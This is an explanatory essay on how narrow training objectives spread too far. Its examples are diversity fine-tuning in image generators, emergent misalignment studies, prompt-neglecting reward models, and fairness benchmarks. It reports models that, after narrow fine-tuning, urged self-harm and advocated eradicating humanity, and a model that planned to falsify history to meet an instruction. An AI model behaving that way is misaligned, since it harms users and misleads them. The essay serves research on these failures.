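The balance between reward and drift also matters, because pushing harder for variety in ordinary requests makes any spillover more damaging. If the developers halve $c$ to 0.25, the share for the doctor reaches 93%, but at full strength the share of wrong historical pictures rises to 53%.

The original generator could limit the damage, because under the formula a picture it would never produce stays impossible, whatever its reward. Adding a penalty $f$ for historical errors to the reward could also help. The odds would then change by a factor of $e^{(1-f)/c}$, so the bonus would do no harm once $f$ reached 1. But the model has to learn to apply that penalty too, and undated portraits of doctors give it little opportunity to do so.

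### Why the broad rule has an advantage

Since the scores don't settle which rule the model learns, the outcome depends on the model and the training method. A much simplified model shows one way in which the effect can spread. It represents each prompt as a vector $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers, and computes the strength of its push towards variety as a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights start at zero. Gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections, then raises the strength to 1 on a typical open-ended prompt $x_0$. On any other prompt, the strength is

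$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x_0)}{\lVert \phi(x_0) \rVert^2}$$

When the two vectors have the same length, this is the cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity. The prompts "A doctor" and "a German soldier in 1943" have a lot in common, since both describe one person in working clothes, identified by occupation. If their cosine is 0.8, then 80% of the push towards variety also applies to the soldier prompt, even though training never rewarded variety on that prompt.

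Real networks aren't linear, and their representations change during training, but the example shows that an objective can spread without the model comparing two rules and choosing the simpler one. It also shows how a model could learn the right limit without being taught it. If pre-training has given the model very different representations for prompts that specify who appears and prompts that don't, fine-tuning on the second kind will have little effect on the first. A language model that rewrites prompts may have an advantage over an image generator trained on captions, because its training data includes a lot of historical text.

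The most closely studied case of this kind of spread is emergent misalignment in language models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity. The training data fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, roughly "give harmful answers". Fine-tuning moved the model some way towards the broad rule, though none of the examples called for harmful answers outside programming.

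*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed that training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. If the same holds for a diversity objective, a generator will tend towards "always diversify" even when it could represent the exception. Learning the narrow rule would be harder but still possible.

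Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution, meaning a model that fitted the training data at least as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere. They repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, on risky financial advice, and varied the learning schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time. They compared pairs of runs in which one run had both the lower training error and the better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap in alignment. The gap shrank as they collected more test answers, so they concluded that no schedule had found a meaningfully narrower solution.

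The equation for $V$ would lead us to expect this result. A learning schedule affects which solution training reaches, but it adds no information about where the bad advice should stop. In most of the model and dataset combinations that Zhang and colleagues tried, models that fit the narrow data more closely were also more misaligned elsewhere. However, they tested only a few families of schedules, and they acknowledge that the runs may all have reached much the same solution.

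A model's behaviour can change broadly without the model having learned a broad aim. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site, using the most upvoted answer to each question in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. This may be because the new training overwrote the models' safety training, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning might likewise make an image generator less accurate about history by damaging its knowledge rather than by teaching it to diversify everywhere.

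### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is ordinary generalisation and that its extent depends on the training data. They measured nearly the same quantity as in the simplified model above. Before any harmful training, they ran the language model on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts drawn from real conversations with chatbots. They used the model's internal activations to calculate each test prompt's distance (one minus cosine similarity) from the average of the training prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model and had another language model rate how harmful its answers were.

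Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. For the original models, the correlation was close to zero. The −0.73 average probably overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each network, although the pattern appeared in many layers. The harmfulness ratings correlated at only 0.60 with human ratings of 200 answers.

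In a further experiment, Li and colleagues kept the content of the training data but changed its form. For example, they turned a question about blood donation and its bad answer into a programming task and a function that gave the same bad advice. Compared with training on the advice versions, training on the code versions reduced misalignment in ordinary conversation by an average of 52.5%. This fits the idea that a lesson carries over to prompts that resemble the ones in training, and is hard to explain if the model simply learns "be harmful" from harmful content.

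These findings are somewhat encouraging for image generators, because an objective trained on portraits of doctors should weaken as requests become less similar. But constrained prompts can still be fairly similar to the training data. Li and colleagues scored their test prompts for open-endedness, meaning how much freedom a prompt leaves for the reply. A request for a poem is very open-ended, and a request to translate a given sentence is much less so. Open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data for the medical, financial and sports advice datasets, but there was no strong relationship for insecure code. "A German soldier in 1943" would probably score high, because it fixes only the features that a diversity objective would change and leaves the pose, the light, the background and most of the face to the generator.

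Overall distance from the training data also fails to predict the effect of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added a random word fragment to the end of a prompt, the harmfulness of the answers could change dramatically. A direction they fitted to the activations predicted these changes better than distance did, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. "A soldier" and "a German soldier in 1943" also differ by only a few words, so a test of a diversity objective would have to check such pairs directly.

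Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with written instructions. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, harmfulness consistently fell with distance. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the correlation between harmfulness and distance varied from −0.66 to 0.69 and averaged about zero. If image systems behave similarly, this contrast could help distinguish the two hypotheses about Gemini. A written rule to vary people might affect a request for a pope as much as a request for a doctor, whereas a tendency that a rewriter learned from examples should weaken on requests less like those examples.

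The similarity account and Soligo and colleagues' result are partly compatible, because training may reach a broad solution more easily than a narrow one even if the effects of that solution fade with distance. They conflict over whether fine-tuning on different harmful datasets produces a single general kind of misalignment. Earlier work had extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model's activations and found it to be nearly the same across several advice datasets. Li and colleagues found little similarity between the directions for advice and for code. Removing the direction of a model trained on insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice raised the latter's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction instead lowered the rate to 1.3%.

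Domingues and colleagues think it is still unclear why narrow training spreads so widely, because each explanation rests on different models, data and training set-ups. They also doubt many of the measurements. Studies have typically used no more than about fifty questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and the results depend on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. A model that has become less capable can also look misaligned.

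They therefore built a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They scored each model only on items outside the subject of its training, so a model trained on insecure code, for example, was not scored on requests for malware. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers.

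The controls became barely more misaligned, which suggests that the content of the answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused most of the spread in these experiments. The upvoted chemistry answers suggest that this isn't always so, however. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

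### Reward models that neglect the prompt

The failure to learn an objective's limits can start in the reward model, before anyone trains the generator. When a reward model learns from pairs of outputs, its training error depends only on the gap between the two scores. Most pairs in a dataset appear under just one prompt, so the model can learn which output was preferred without taking the prompt into account.

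Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found signs of this in language. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, to score pairs of answers from two of its training datasets, then replaced each prompt with others picked at random from the same dataset. The gaps between the answers' scores stayed centred on their original values, even though the answers were now paired with different prompts.

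To study the problem, they split the reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

The prompt-free reward $r_2$ depends on the answer alone, while the prompt-related reward $r_1$ depends on the prompt as well. For a pair of answers, they look for the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\Delta r - \Delta r_2)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the full gap between the two scores, $\sigma$ turns a gap into the probability that the first answer wins, and the average is over the prompts that could have led to this pair. Subtracting the prompt-free gap leaves neither answer with an advantage on average, so any remaining preference must come from the particular prompt.

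The diversity bonus $D(y)$ depends only on who is in the picture, not on the prompt. If $w(x) = 1$ throughout training, a reward model that adds the bonus to every picture's score fits all the comparisons perfectly. The generator will then earn the bonus for varied pictures of 1943 soldiers too. Adding historical prompts to the generator's training could make the problem worse, because the reward model would reward the error directly.

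Mao and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt reverses the preference, which is close to what a constrained prompt does. For half of the comparisons in a human preference dataset, they added a copy with an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, whichever would make the losing answer win. A reward model that accounted for the prompt correctly could learn both preferences.

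Ordinary training on the mixture didn't achieve this. The resulting model, which had about a billion parameters, based its scores mostly on the answer alone, and this prompt-free part of the score favoured the answers that had originally lost. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the added comparisons being easier to learn, because length decides them. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the model averaged 46.4%, against 52.0% for one trained only on the original data. A training method that prioritises comparisons in which the two answers' prompt-free scores are close raised the average to 51.6%. The instructions were artificial and the model was small, but the experiment shows that a reward model can fail to learn a contrast even when its training data include it.

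Reward models take some account of the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared a model's average score for the answers to each prompt with the average human rating of those answers. With the real prompts, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. When one fixed instruction replaced every prompt, they fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the scores partly reflected how well the answers suited their prompts.

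Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also point out that a test based on gaps misses any change that affects both answers equally. If an unrelated prompt lowers both scores by three points, the gap stays the same, although the reward model has responded to the mismatch. This weakens the case that QRM-Llama3-8B neglects its prompts. But for a diversity objective, only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to every picture's score for a prompt doesn't change which picture wins, and the amount cancels out in the formula for the optimum. A reward model could shift all its scores because a prompt is about 1943 and still score the wrong soldier above the right one.

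*RMGAP* (2026) describes a more direct way to test whether a preference depends on the prompt. The benchmark takes four answers in different styles and pairs each with a prompt that suits it. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. To do well, a reward model has to rank a different answer first when the prompt calls for a different style, but keep the same answer first when only the wording changes. The same design would work for pictures. A reward model could score the same two pictures of soldiers first for "a soldier" and then for "a German soldier in 1943".

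### The missing experiment on images

Most of this evidence comes from language models trained on harmful text. Harmful advice conflicts with a chatbot's earlier safety training, so fine-tuning on it may undo that training as well as teach new behaviour. Training a model to produce varied pictures of doctors involves no such conflict. Some studies have produced emergent misalignment from more innocuous material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, but they still measured harmful behaviour rather than errors about who belongs in a scene. Li and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show how far the effect of a reward would spread.

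A brief search found no study that had run the obvious experiment, which is to fine-tune an image generator for diversity on open-ended prompts and then test it on constrained ones. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Overcorrection* that fine-tuning methods like Shen and colleagues' tend to add diversity where it doesn't belong. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Their tests cover existing generators, steering during generation, and prompt rewriting.

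*FairImagen* (2025) includes historical prompts such as "a middle ages blacksmith". A method that adds words to the prompt introduced women into the resulting pictures, while the paper's own method, which adjusts the system without further training, kept the blacksmiths male. Neither method fine-tunes the generator, so the comparison doesn't show what a generator learns from open-ended examples.

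*Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023) uses fine-tuning, and its design would suit a test of how far a learned objective spreads. The researchers generated about 89,000 pictures from prompts that combined 57 ethnicities with 170 professions, then fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on them. In one condition, the training prompts named each person's ethnicity and gender, and in the other they left both out. A model trained with those words can learn that they account for the variety in the pictures, whereas a model trained without them can only associate the variety with the profession, or perhaps with people in general, so its objective seems more likely to spread. The basic prompt template has slots for age, clothing and location, but none for historical period.

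A direct test could start from these two conditions and add a control trained on the same prompts without the varied pictures. Researchers would then ask all three generators for a soldier of 1943 and a US senator of the 1800s. Forgetting would be an unlikely explanation if only the generators trained for variety drew the wrong people more often than before, but drew the right ones when a prompt specified who should appear. That result would meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation.

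## What tests of diversity and equal treatment have measured

Without a direct test of fine-tuning, the best evidence comes from tests of finished systems. Some researchers have checked whether image generators put the wrong people into historical scenes. Others have checked whether language models treat groups alike even when the facts or the context call for a difference. Diversity and equal treatment each suit many requests but not all, so a good test of either needs requests of both kinds. Otherwise an image generator could pass by always diversifying when the prompts are all open-ended, or by never diversifying when they all constrain who should appear.

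### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Wan and colleagues built a benchmark called DoFaiR to measure how much a diversity instruction reduces historical accuracy. It has 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each entry lists a historical event, a group of people who took part in it, and the races or genders in that group. GPT-4o generated the events and groups, then labelled them using Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

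The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without a diversity instruction. One version of the instruction asked for people from diverse racial groups, and the other said that anyone could be a member of the group, regardless of skin colour or race. The FairFace classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial groups.

DoFaiR's main measure is the share of seven racial groups whose presence or absence is correct in a picture. Suppose a picture of the US Founding Fathers, who were all white, shows two white men, a Black man and an East Asian man. The picture is correct for white people and for the four groups it leaves out, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. A second measure subtracts the true number of groups from the number shown and divides by seven, which gives 2/7, or 29%. A third is based only on the most common group in the picture, which is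 white, so the picture gets a full score. The main measure is lenient, since a plainly false picture still scores 71%, and a modest fall in the score can mean that many people are depicted wrongly.

The table gives DALL·E 3's results on race. A picture loses one-seventh of its score for each wrong group, so the accuracy figures convert directly into the average number of wrong groups per picture.

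| Instruction | Accuracy on groups present | Groups wrong per picture | Groups shown beyond the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| "Diverse groups" | 56.6% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| "Irrespective of race" | 56.4% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| "Diverse groups", plus retrieved facts | 68.6% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective of race", plus retrieved facts | 69.5% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The instructions mostly added people who weren't there, as the last two columns show. With an instruction, the number of groups wrongly shown rose from about 1.9 per picture to 2.5 or 2.6, while the number wrongly left out barely fell, from about 0.6 to 0.5. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% or 58.6%.

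DALL·E 3 got two and a half groups wrong even without an instruction. The classifier probably made some of these mistakes, since it has to tell white, Latino and Middle Eastern faces apart in generated pictures. The differences between rows are therefore more reliable than the figures in any one row.

The instructions made the pictures more racially diverse in 54.7% of cases. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases, with no measurable drop in the rest.

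Wan and colleagues then tried to keep the instruction while repairing its effects. They had a language model "think step by step" before the picture was made, but this brought accuracy only to about the level without an instruction. Sometimes the model correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, then planned to change this in the picture to satisfy the instruction, rather than treating it as a limit on the aim.

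The more successful method, Fact-Augmented Intervention, adds facts about the participants to the image prompt. When a language model supplied the facts from memory, accuracy was 66.1% with one instruction and 60.9% with the other. When the facts came from Wikipedia, accuracy was about 69% with both, higher than with no instruction. But the test favours the Wikipedia version, because the researchers retrieved its facts with the same search process they had used to label the benchmark.

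The paper's race figures are more reliable than its gender figures. For gender, it prints the same four scores for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion under the "diverse groups" instruction, which looks like a copying error. The apparent error also affects the paper's headline figure, a 181.66% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, because that figure averages four percentages for DALL·E 3, one of which comes from the repeated row. For race alone, the average increase is about 57%.

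DoFaiR tests the effect of diversity instructions in the prompt. A generator that draws diverse racial groups at a historical event because the prompt asks for them has followed the prompt. The mistake is adding that instruction to every request. The benchmark shows how much damage an aim does when it is applied outside its scope. It would work equally well on a fine-tuned generator, but Wan and colleagues didn't test one.

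It is tempting to conclude that accuracy and diversity are simply opposed. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, prove that they are, in a limited sense. Suppose each question has $k$ possible answers and a model gets a share $a$ right. Measure variety by the entropy of its answers, scaled so that 1 means every answer is equally common and 0 means the model always gives the same one. Then variety can be no higher than

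$$g_k(a) = -\frac{1-a}{\log k}\log\frac{1-a}{k-1} - \frac{a\log a}{\log k}$$

With four racial groups, a model that is 90% accurate can score at most 0.31 for variety. A model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time and can score 1.

This limit applies to a set of questions that each have one right answer, so a model can still be accurate on those questions and varied on others. Huang and colleagues test for this combination with 19 US statistics, such as crime rates and life expectancy. In their objective queries, they ask which group has the highest or lowest rate. In their subjective queries, they describe an individual case, such as a portrait of someone likely to shoplift, in which group statistics shouldn't settle the answer. Of the six language models and four image generators they tested, GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 did notably well. The theorem is an argument for limiting where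 a diversity objective applies, because a model that handles every request in the same way has to give up either accuracy or diversity.

### Image generators without an added instruction

Friedrich and colleagues tested nine generators without adding any diversity instruction of their own. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 60 prompts. Twenty leave sex and race open ("farmer"), 20 fix the sex ("pope") and 20 fix the race ("samurai"). They made 100 pictures for each prompt and had another model, LLaVA, label the people in them.

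The results are scored by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the sexes or races shown in the pictures that should appear, and recall is the share of those that should appear that are shown. If pictures of popes show both women and men, precision on sex is one half, because all popes have been men. If pictures of farmers show only men, precision is perfect but recall is one half, because women are missing.

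Nearly all the generators had high precision, meaning they rarely added variety where it didn't belong. Most had poor recall, meaning they often failed to add variety where it was appropriate. Adobe Firefly was the exception, with the best recall and a clear tendency to over-diversify. It still came first on the combined score, which weights the two errors equally, so the ranking alone doesn't show that tendency.

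Friedrich and colleagues then tested several ways of adding diversity to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering it towards a random sex and race, whatever the prompt, produced more people who didn't fit the prompt. The method with the highest precision and recall used a language model to judge which attributes each prompt left open and rewrite the prompt accordingly. In this small test, improving precision therefore didn't require giving up recall.

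The generators also did better when a word stated the attribute, as "firewoman" does, than when they had to infer it, as with "pope". Prompts with historical settings nearly always require inference. But 60 prompts is a small sample, and some of the labels are questionable. For example, "Olympic medal winner" is on the list of prompts with a fixed race.

More recent image generators seem to produce too little variety, at least on open-ended prompts. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) covers 3,200 pictures from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. More than 96% of the people were classified as white, and only 29.4% of those in OpenAI's pictures were women. Google and OpenAI may have narrowed their diversity objectives, dropped them or never applied them to these models. The prompts were neutral rather than historical, so the results don't show whether either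 generator would still add diversity to pictures of a 1943 soldier.

A historically implausible person in a generated picture does not by itself show that a diversity objective caused the mistake. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 pictures with three open models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell. Each prompt described a person doing something timeless, such as farming or listening to music, in one of ten periods between the 17th and 21st centuries. They had GPT-4o estimate a plausible mix of people for each activity and period, then compared that estimate with the faces in the pictures.

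White people were generally over-represented, but in some categories, including religion and agriculture, non-white people appeared much more often than GPT-4o estimated. FLUX.1 showed too many men even in cooking scenes, yet it showed mostly women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries, where GPT-4o predicted men. The errors go in different directions for different activities, so an objective that adds variety everywhere wouldn't produce this pattern. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suggest that the pattern reflects correlations in the training data.

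The same generators also put modern objects into old scenes, such as headphones in the 18th century and a smartphone in the 1950s. An automated check flagged anachronisms in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and 25% of those of the 1930s. The check agreed with the majority of human judges 75% of the time. In many of these pictures, the activity in the prompt seems to have influenced the result more than the date did. A generator that draws headphones because the prompt mentions music could also draw the people it associates with that activity today.

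The demographic comparison is rough because it relies on GPT-4o's estimates rather than historical records, and because the prompts specify a period but no country. Many of the prompts therefore constrain the answer only a little. For example, "A person farming in the 17th century" could describe almost anyone.

### Equal treatment in language models

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, describe a similar problem in text. Claude told them that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. Wang and colleagues attribute such answers to a lack of difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently when facts or context call for it.

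Existing tests would have missed the problem. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 rewarded ignoring group differences. One such test changes the sex, age or race of a person in a decision about a loan or a job, and counts any change in the answer as bias. This is reasonable for loans, but a test with only such questions gives a model that always treats groups alike as high a score as one that treats them differently when appropriate.

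Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts about religion, employment, US law and asylum. One legal question is which item a clothing shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The other four benchmarks are normative, with answers that depend on values. They cover affirmative action, cultural appropriation, the harm done by assumptions about people and the harm done by offensive phrases.

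Two scores summarise the results. On the 1,000 questions that call for a difference, let $A$ be the number of right answers, $B$ the number that pick the wrong group and $C$ the number that wrongly treat the groups alike. On the 1,000 questions that call for equal treatment, let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers of answers that wrongly pick the first or the second group. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

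DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model recognises. CtxtAware falls as the model draws more distinctions where it shouldn't. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever there is a correct choice, scores 1 on DiffAware but 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores one-third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o were the fairest by older standards, scoring between 0.95 and 1.0 on two popular benchmarks, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but no higher DiffAware scores. If low scores came simply from a lack of knowledge or skill, one would expect both to improve with capability.

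The researchers also tried four published instructions meant to reduce bias on three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. The instructions could also reverse factual answers, so that a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would say that neither sex was after being told to be fair. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because a model instructed to be less biased is more likely to grant one group's claim than to refuse both.

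One of these instructions states that it is illegal to take any protected characteristic into account, so a model that then ignores sex is following the instruction. Another asks only for an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes. A model can meet that request and still report an accurate employment figure, so a model that changes the figure has applied the aim of fairness too broadly. Instructions that encouraged the models to notice differences had the opposite drawback, raising DiffAware but lowering CtxtAware. A one-sentence instruction is unlikely to be enough for a model to judge when a difference matters.

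The descriptive questions provide the clearer evidence, because a low score on the affirmative-action benchmark may mean that a model applies equal treatment too widely or that it answers as an opponent of affirmative action would. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute the values in these benchmarks. The 2,000 legal questions are rewordings of a small set of scenarios, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Most of the suite reflects US or Western norms, and success at multiple choice may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

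### Missing ability or unused ability

A model may score low on DiffAware because it cannot recognise when a group difference matters, or because it can but treats the groups equally anyway. Only the second case would fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires the model to have the ability needed to achieve the intended goal.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue for the second explanation. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied emergent misalignment.) They think that models apply the easier rule of treating everyone alike instead of working out whether a difference matters in a given case and what follows from it. Their method therefore splits the task into two steps. The model first reads the philosopher John Rawls's two principles of justice and decides which applies, answering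 "liberty" for equal treatment or "difference" for different treatment. It then answers the original question.

Tests of the two-step method on the normative half of the benchmark used ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and the large Chinese models Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The method had the best DiffAware score of five methods in 28 of 40 comparisons (ten models on four benchmarks). The other four methods were asking directly, asking again after a request to remove bias, supplying Rawls's principles without the first step, and showing two solved examples from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6-Luna, a much newer model than those Wang and colleagues tested, still scored worse when asked again. On affirmative action, its DiffAware score fell from 76.8% to an average of 24.8% over three follow-ups, although one of these only repeated the question.

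The gains in DiffAware look less impressive alongside the results on questions that call for equal treatment. The table gives the share of correct answers on both kinds of affirmative-action question, calculated from the paper's scores. For the last column, the researchers replaced the model's first-step answer with the correct one.

| Model and type of question | Asked directly | Two steps | Two steps, correct label supplied |
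|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, difference called for | 77% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, equal treatment called for | 44% | 14% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6, difference called for | 29% | 81% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.6, equal treatment called for | 95% | 52% | 93% |
| GLM-5.1, difference called for | 12% | 79% | 79% |
| GLM-5.1, equal treatment called for | 99% | 63% | 92% |

When asked directly, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 get nearly all the equal-treatment questions right and few of the others, much as they would if they over-applied a rule of equal treatment. The two-step method corrects this but goes too far, making them less accurate on the equal-treatment questions. Both models still become more accurate overall, whereas GPT-5.6-Luna's overall accuracy falls from 60.4% to 51.9%.

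When given the correct label, all three models do well on both kinds of question, so they can treat groups alike or differently as the question requires. They lack, or don't use, the ability to identify when each treatment applies, which is the scope of the objective.

The first step doesn't make that judgement reliably. Half of the questions in each benchmark call for a difference, so an accurate model would answer "difference" about half the time. Llama-3-8B gave that answer at least 98.9% of the time on every benchmark. GPT-5.6-Luna's rate ranged from 10.6% on cultural appropriation to 96.7% on affirmative action. Zhang and colleagues accept that the shortcut may have moved from the second step to the first.

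The second step doesn't always depend on the first, either. On cultural appropriation, Kimi-K2.6 chose "difference" for only one question in 2,000, yet its DiffAware rose from 62.7% to 79.3%. Something other than the label must have helped, perhaps the extra turn or the mention of justice. "Liberty" may be a misleading label for equal treatment when the question is who may wear a war bonnet. On the two benchmarks about harm, correct and incorrect labels often led to similar results. Qwen3-8B's DiffAware on offensive phrases was 4.9% with correct labels and 11.2% with incorrect ones.

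Not all the models defaulted to equal treatment on the questions about harmful assumptions. The published scores imply that at least five of the ten, when asked directly, got about 1% or less of the equal-treatment questions right, while guessing would have got a third right. These models were all small and nearly always picked a group.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the rule inside seven of the open models. They gave each model the same question twice, once with the correct first-step label and once with the opposite label, and recorded which neurons became more or less active. This produced one set of neurons associated with difference and another with equal treatment. They then switched off the 100 most strongly associated neurons in each layer while the model answered affirmative-action questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.2 percentage points on questions that called for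 a difference and 20.4 points on questions that called for equal treatment. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively.

The equal-treatment set was about 11% smaller on average, and its neurons were more likely to be active together. When the researchers asked questions without any label, the equal-treatment set was more active in over 70% of cases in six of the seven models (all but Gemma-2-9B). Zhang and colleagues regard this as evidence that equal treatment is the simpler and more accessible rule.

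The experiment with switched-off neurons is good evidence that these neurons affect the answers, but weaker evidence for a default. The method finds neurons that respond to the supplied label, so some may represent the word "liberty" or "difference" rather than a principle. The neurons' activity also fits poorly with the models' answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the equal-treatment neurons were more active in 1,963 of 2,000 cases. Yet when asked directly about affirmative action, this model picked the right group in 61% of the cases that called for a difference and wrongly picked a group in 60% of the cases that didn't.

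The strongest evidence that models have an ability they don't use is therefore how Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 behave on affirmative action, though that is a question of values. Zhang and colleagues left out the descriptive benchmarks because a wrong answer on those might reflect missing knowledge, so they didn't test whether a model that denies a known fact in the name of fairness would state it correctly when asked in two steps.

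### Tracing the errors to training

These tests show models applying aims too widely, but none traces the error to a training signal. Wan and colleagues put the aim into the prompt themselves. Firefly over-diversifies, but DivBench can't show whether the cause is the image model's training or a step that changes the prompt. The language models were all tested only after fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning caused the error.

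Wang and colleagues suspect fine-tuning, since more capable models didn't score higher on DiffAware. But a habit of answering "both equally" could also come from pre-training, because people often write that everyone should be treated the same. The test format may also contribute, because a third option that favours neither group can look like the safe choice.

Comparing pre-trained and fine-tuned language models would be informative and fairly easy, because the developers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen publish both versions of many of their models. Researchers could put the same questions to both, adding a few solved examples to help the pre-trained version follow the format. If the pre-trained version correctly identified differences and the fine-tuned version answered that there were none, fine-tuning would be the likely cause of the error.

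Researchers would need to check whether the fine-tuning data had rewarded equal treatment even on questions that called for different treatment. If so, the cause would be a faulty specification, not goal misgeneralisation.

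## The same failure with other objectives in language models

Researchers and companies have traced some errors of scope in language models to particular rewards or datasets, but nobody has yet done this for the fairness errors. One case began with a reward for a playful writing style, and another with examples of helpful office assistance. A third case is the refusal of harmless requests, which researchers have measured since 2023, although developers keep most of the training data behind it private.

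### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

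The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time staff noticed that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

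The system prompt could explain some of this, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more about fantasy games. To find out whether training had strengthened the habit, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning. Codex compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither, so differences in topic can't explain the result. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It tended to score outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets, though this figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

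OpenAI gave this reward only in the Nerdy condition, but staff found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

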